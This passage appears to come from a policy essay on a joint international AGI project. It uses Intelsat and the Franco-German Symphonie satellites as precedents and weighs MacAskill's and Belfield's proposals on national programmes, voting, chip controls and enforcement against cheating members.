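| Support needed for important decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Usually governors with two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
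| Separate systems | Members were expected to use Intelsat | Allowed after consultation | No frontier training without approval |

Members built national systems beside Intelsat. Canada launched its first domestic communications satellite in November 1972, and Indonesia followed in 1976. Under the permanent treaty (text published by the United Nations, 1981), a member planning a domestic system had to consult Intelsat's board on whether its radio signals and orbits would interfere with Intelsat's. A member planning an international system had to consult on both this and whether the system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". In both cases Intelsat could only make recommendations. The rules did not apply to satellites that a country used solely for national security.

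Intelsat applied the test of economic harm leniently. By 1986 it had considered six separate international systems, including European and Arab ones, and found that none would harm it significantly, according to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986). The United States had argued for a single global system in the 1960s, but in November 1984 President Reagan decided that the country needed separate international systems too.

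Domestic satellites largely complemented Intelsat because they did a different job. A Canadian broadcaster could reach remote towns through a Canadian satellite and other continents through Intelsat. Regional satellites and undersea cables later competed with Intelsat directly and exposed a weakness in its pricing. Intelsat charged everyone the same for a given service, although calls cost less to carry on busy routes than on quiet ones.

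Suppose a call costs Intelsat 2 on a busy route and 10 on a quiet one, with equal traffic on both. Intelsat can cover its costs by charging 6 on both. If a rival offers the busy route for 3, Intelsat loses those customers and has to charge 10 on the quiet route. In practice, competition in rich countries pushed Intelsat to lower its prices everywhere. Those countries gradually lost interest in supporting a system partly meant to benefit poorer ones, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

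National satellite systems did continue beside Intelsat, but this precedent is weaker for AGI. An AI model that can do research might help its owner overtake the joint project, whereas a satellite that carries Canadian television doesn't help Canada design a better satellite. Military uses of AI are also harder to separate from civilian ones. A treaty that exempted AI for national security, as Intelsat's did for satellites, would let every member build the systems that the joint project's monopoly was supposed to prevent.

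### National programmes as bargaining power

European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat in the early 1960s, but realised they didn't have the technology. In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to develop their own satellites, called Symphonie. The CIA's declassified memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) concluded that the two countries wanted to catch up with American industry and avoid a minor role in Intelsat.

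Symphonie helped its backers before it had launched anything. By December 1970, Intelsat's members had accepted that regional systems could be allowed, under pressure from Symphonie's backers, some other European countries and Japan. The share of Intelsat's contracts going to firms outside the United States had also risen, from nothing for the first satellites to between 28% and 37% for the fourth generation. The CIA thought the attempt to build up European technology had helped to some extent.

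Symphonie wasn't the only reason for the change. The Americans had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. Schwartz adds that they weakened their case for a single system by proposing separate satellites for domestic use, after which the Europeans pressed harder.

Symphonie gave France and Germany bargaining power, but its expected cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970. The two countries had agreed to divide the contracts equally between their industries, and they had to rearrange the work several times to keep the balance. They also had no suitable rocket. NASA launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975, but only on condition that they were for experimental and humanitarian use, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

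ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a company's account of its own origins, says the American restrictions persuaded Europe to develop its own rocket. If that is right, an attempt to protect the joint satellite system helped create a lasting competitor in another part of the space industry. A project that cut other countries off from AI chips might have a similar effect.

MacAskill thinks American allies could use the same kind of threat to get a joint AGI project. They could threaten to start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the company European countries created to compete with Boeing, or to withhold chipmaking equipment. Belfield suggests a project combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it very much a second choice, partly because several of these countries depend on the United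 States for their defence.

A rival programme can be worth having even if it never builds anything. Suppose a joint project would be worth 100 to the United States and its allies together. Without a deal, the United States would get 70 from its own project and the allies would get 5. Cooperating would therefore add 25. If they split that gain equally, the United States gets 82.5 and the allies get 17.5.

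Now suppose the allies build a programme that would give them 20 without a deal and reduce the American figure to 60. An equal split of the gain would then give the United States 70 and the allies 30. The allies are 12.5 better off, so the programme is worth building if it costs less than that. But the total gain from cooperating has fallen from 25 to 20. If the allies' programme became much stronger, the remaining gain might be too small to make a deal worthwhile.

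Before the treaty, a credible national programme can complement the joint project by helping its government win a place in it. After the treaty, the two can become substitutes, because the national programme has to stop or accept the joint project's supervision. By then, its staff, suppliers and political supporters will want to keep it going. France was determined to continue the Symphonie satellite programme even after its cost had tripled and Intelsat had made concessions.

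Europe's current AI projects give it only a weak threat to make, because its gigafactories still have no builders. Forethought argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. That may be true, but a weak threat will probably win the allies only a small share.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposed four institutions in 2024. The last was an allied partnership, and the other three would give national governments more to do.

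| Institution | Main job | Likely effect on national programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Assesses the risks of large training runs, checks security and may block a model's release | Needs more national testing and inspection |
| International AI Agency | Brings national rules into line, checks that countries follow them and promotes research | Complements national regulators |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Denies advanced chips to countries without approved regulation | Gives countries a reason to build up regulation, but limits those that don't |
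| Allied partnership | Trains frontier models for the United States, its allies and companies | Absorbs national and private frontier projects |

Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project. Governments would agree to buy a future generation of chips, build one large cluster and train one model. If the pilot worked, they would repeat the process on a larger scale, as CERN's members have done with successive accelerators. The partnership would take over other frontier projects only after that.

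A joint project wouldn't need to ban national programmes. Chip companies would sell their best chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the project. National programmes could still train smaller models or adapt the project's. Once the project had moved on to newer chips, it could sell the old ones to approved users in member countries. This is less strict than the ban MacAskill originally proposed, though a programme that could never buy the latest chips would not be much freer than one that needed a licence.

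Belfield ranks the allied partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. A national project comes first on security and a private one on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the partnership's other advantages depend on governments agreeing to build it.

The two plans differ most over who makes decisions. MacAskill would let four founders block a major decision. In Belfield's partnership, the United States would probably consult its allies and then decide. The allies' main protection would be the freedom to leave, as in the American-led F-35 fighter programme. But a threat to leave is serious only if a country has an alternative. An ally that had dismissed its AI engineers and couldn't buy advanced chips would have little influence, so Belfield's plan gives allies a stronger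 reason to keep some national capacity.

Belfield writes that the partnership could either complement national supercomputing projects or substitute for them. For ordinary science it would probably do neither, since a chemist using a Japanese supercomputer doesn't need the world's largest AI cluster. It would substitute for any national machine that a government had bought to train frontier models.

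### What would be left for national programmes?

A ban on all frontier training would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly, covering only very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered viruses.

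MacAskill worries most that AI able to do AI research could improve so quickly that people lose control of it, or that a small lead becomes an overwhelming one. National programmes and companies could continue to build large models for other purposes. He particularly wants AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policies, settle ethical questions and find agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for this through grants, prizes or promises to buy a system once it met a set standard.

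National programmes would then complement the joint project. A ministry with a good AI forecasting system will be better prepared if the project is about to transform the world's economy. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race, because they could still benefit from advanced AI.

It is hard to decide what the narrower monopoly covers. An AI that writes excellent software for hospitals may also write software for training AI. Someone could also give a permitted model a forbidden ability with some further training. Forethought acknowledges that such problems may be too hard to solve. MacAskill replies that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every kind, and that inspectors would have only a handful of companies to watch. But inspectors would have to recognise a dangerous model before anyone misused it, whereas fraud investigators can usually wait until after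 the crime.

Safety research and testing would become more important under either kind of monopoly. Each founder in MacAskill's plan votes on when to deploy a model. A government without its own experts would have to trust the company that built the model or the Americans who managed the project. The vote of a government whose own institute had tested the model would be an independent check, especially if the founders' institutes used different methods.

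National teams could also watch for misconduct by the project, which Hadshar and Davidson feared nobody outside a monopoly would notice. Testing institutes could preserve some of the expertise this needs, but people who only test models gradually lose touch with how developers build them. Founders could send engineers to work on the project for a year or two and then bring them home. The project would have to give them real access, which its security staff would probably oppose.

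### Would governments agree to it?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to join. Other countries would share the cost, which he thinks could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They would also supply researchers and guarantee access to chips. Forethought's history of Intelsat points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

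American leaders don't seem to be looking for partners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the country will stay ahead of China "and all others". It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In December, the NSA was reportedly considering rules that would also tighten national control and might let it see code-breaking discoveries first. An alliance is still possible, but a government that expects to win alone has little reason to let four other countries block its decisions.

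The allies might hesitate too. Eight founders would share 15% of the votes, less than 2% each on average, and would give up the right to build frontier AI independently. In 1964 the other members of Intelsat had nearly 40% of the votes, although they had less to offer the Americans than today's allies do. MacAskill accepts that most of the world would have no real say, because he doubts that the United States would agree to anything fairer. He hopes to compensate by sharing profits.

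Leaving Taiwan out of the founding group is also a problem because the plan relies on the founders controlling the chip supply, and the most important factories belong to a Taiwanese company, TSMC. Taiwan could join later in return for a discounted share of the project, but it would then be helping to enforce rules it had no part in writing.

China might see the arrangement as a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet seem determined to race towards superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A project that combined the resources of nine countries, trained much larger models and cut off trade with anyone who refused its terms could provoke China. MacAskill would invite China to join, but as a minor investor in a project where the United States had most of the votes.

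Bureaucracy may be easier to limit. Letting the United States decide everyday questions would avoid many of the delays that slowed Symphonie. Intelsat also chose contractors by price and quality, without guaranteeing each country a share of the work. But dividing the data centres among members would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train when the computers were spread out. Developers have since learned to train across several sites, so the slowdown may now be smaller.

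### Could the project stop members from cheating?

The United States would be the most dangerous cheat, because it would have half the data centres and probably the company that built the AI. It could take control of both once the project had created AGI. The shutdown switches and the divided weights are meant to prevent this.

If any one of nine leaders could shut down the joint project's data centres, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for political advantage, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 9% a year. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that risk but make it harder to stop a real takeover. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

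Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy it. Belfield describes a design for chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. Such chips could stop a member from secretly training a new model, but engineers would first have to develop them and install them in very large numbers.

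Smaller members and outsiders would find it difficult to train a frontier model secretly with today's methods. They would need a huge number of chips, and at many stages of chip production only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, recording who owns it and inspecting data centres at random.

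But these controls depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield says the case for them would be much weaker if it didn't. MacAskill himself considers a future in which AI makes training 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A model that had needed 10²⁷ operations would then need 10²², about a thirtieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The project could lower its limit, but it would eventually have to inspect universities and small companies as well as the largest data centres. It could instead try to keep the new methods secret, but that would be harder than protecting model weights because engineers can remember the methods.

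Open-weight models make the monopoly even harder to maintain. They are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Members could forbid their own companies to release new ones, but Chinese developers could continue if China stayed outside the project. If open models were six months behind and kept improving at the same rate, the project could pause for only six months before anyone with enough computers had an equally capable model.

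MacAskill proposes that the project train much larger models to increase its lead. He says he would gladly accept getting AGI sooner in return for more control over the final stages. This is risky because the world would certainly have less time to prepare, while the larger lead could disappear if a thief stole the weights or a rival found a cheaper method. Giving other countries access to the project's models could also reduce its lead, since they could use distillation to train copies.

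A temporary monopoly can still be useful. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at the right time could be extremely valuable. But if members expect the monopoly to last only a few years, each has a reason to keep enough engineers and computers to restart its own programme afterwards. The project would then have to distinguish these reserves from national programmes that had never really stopped.
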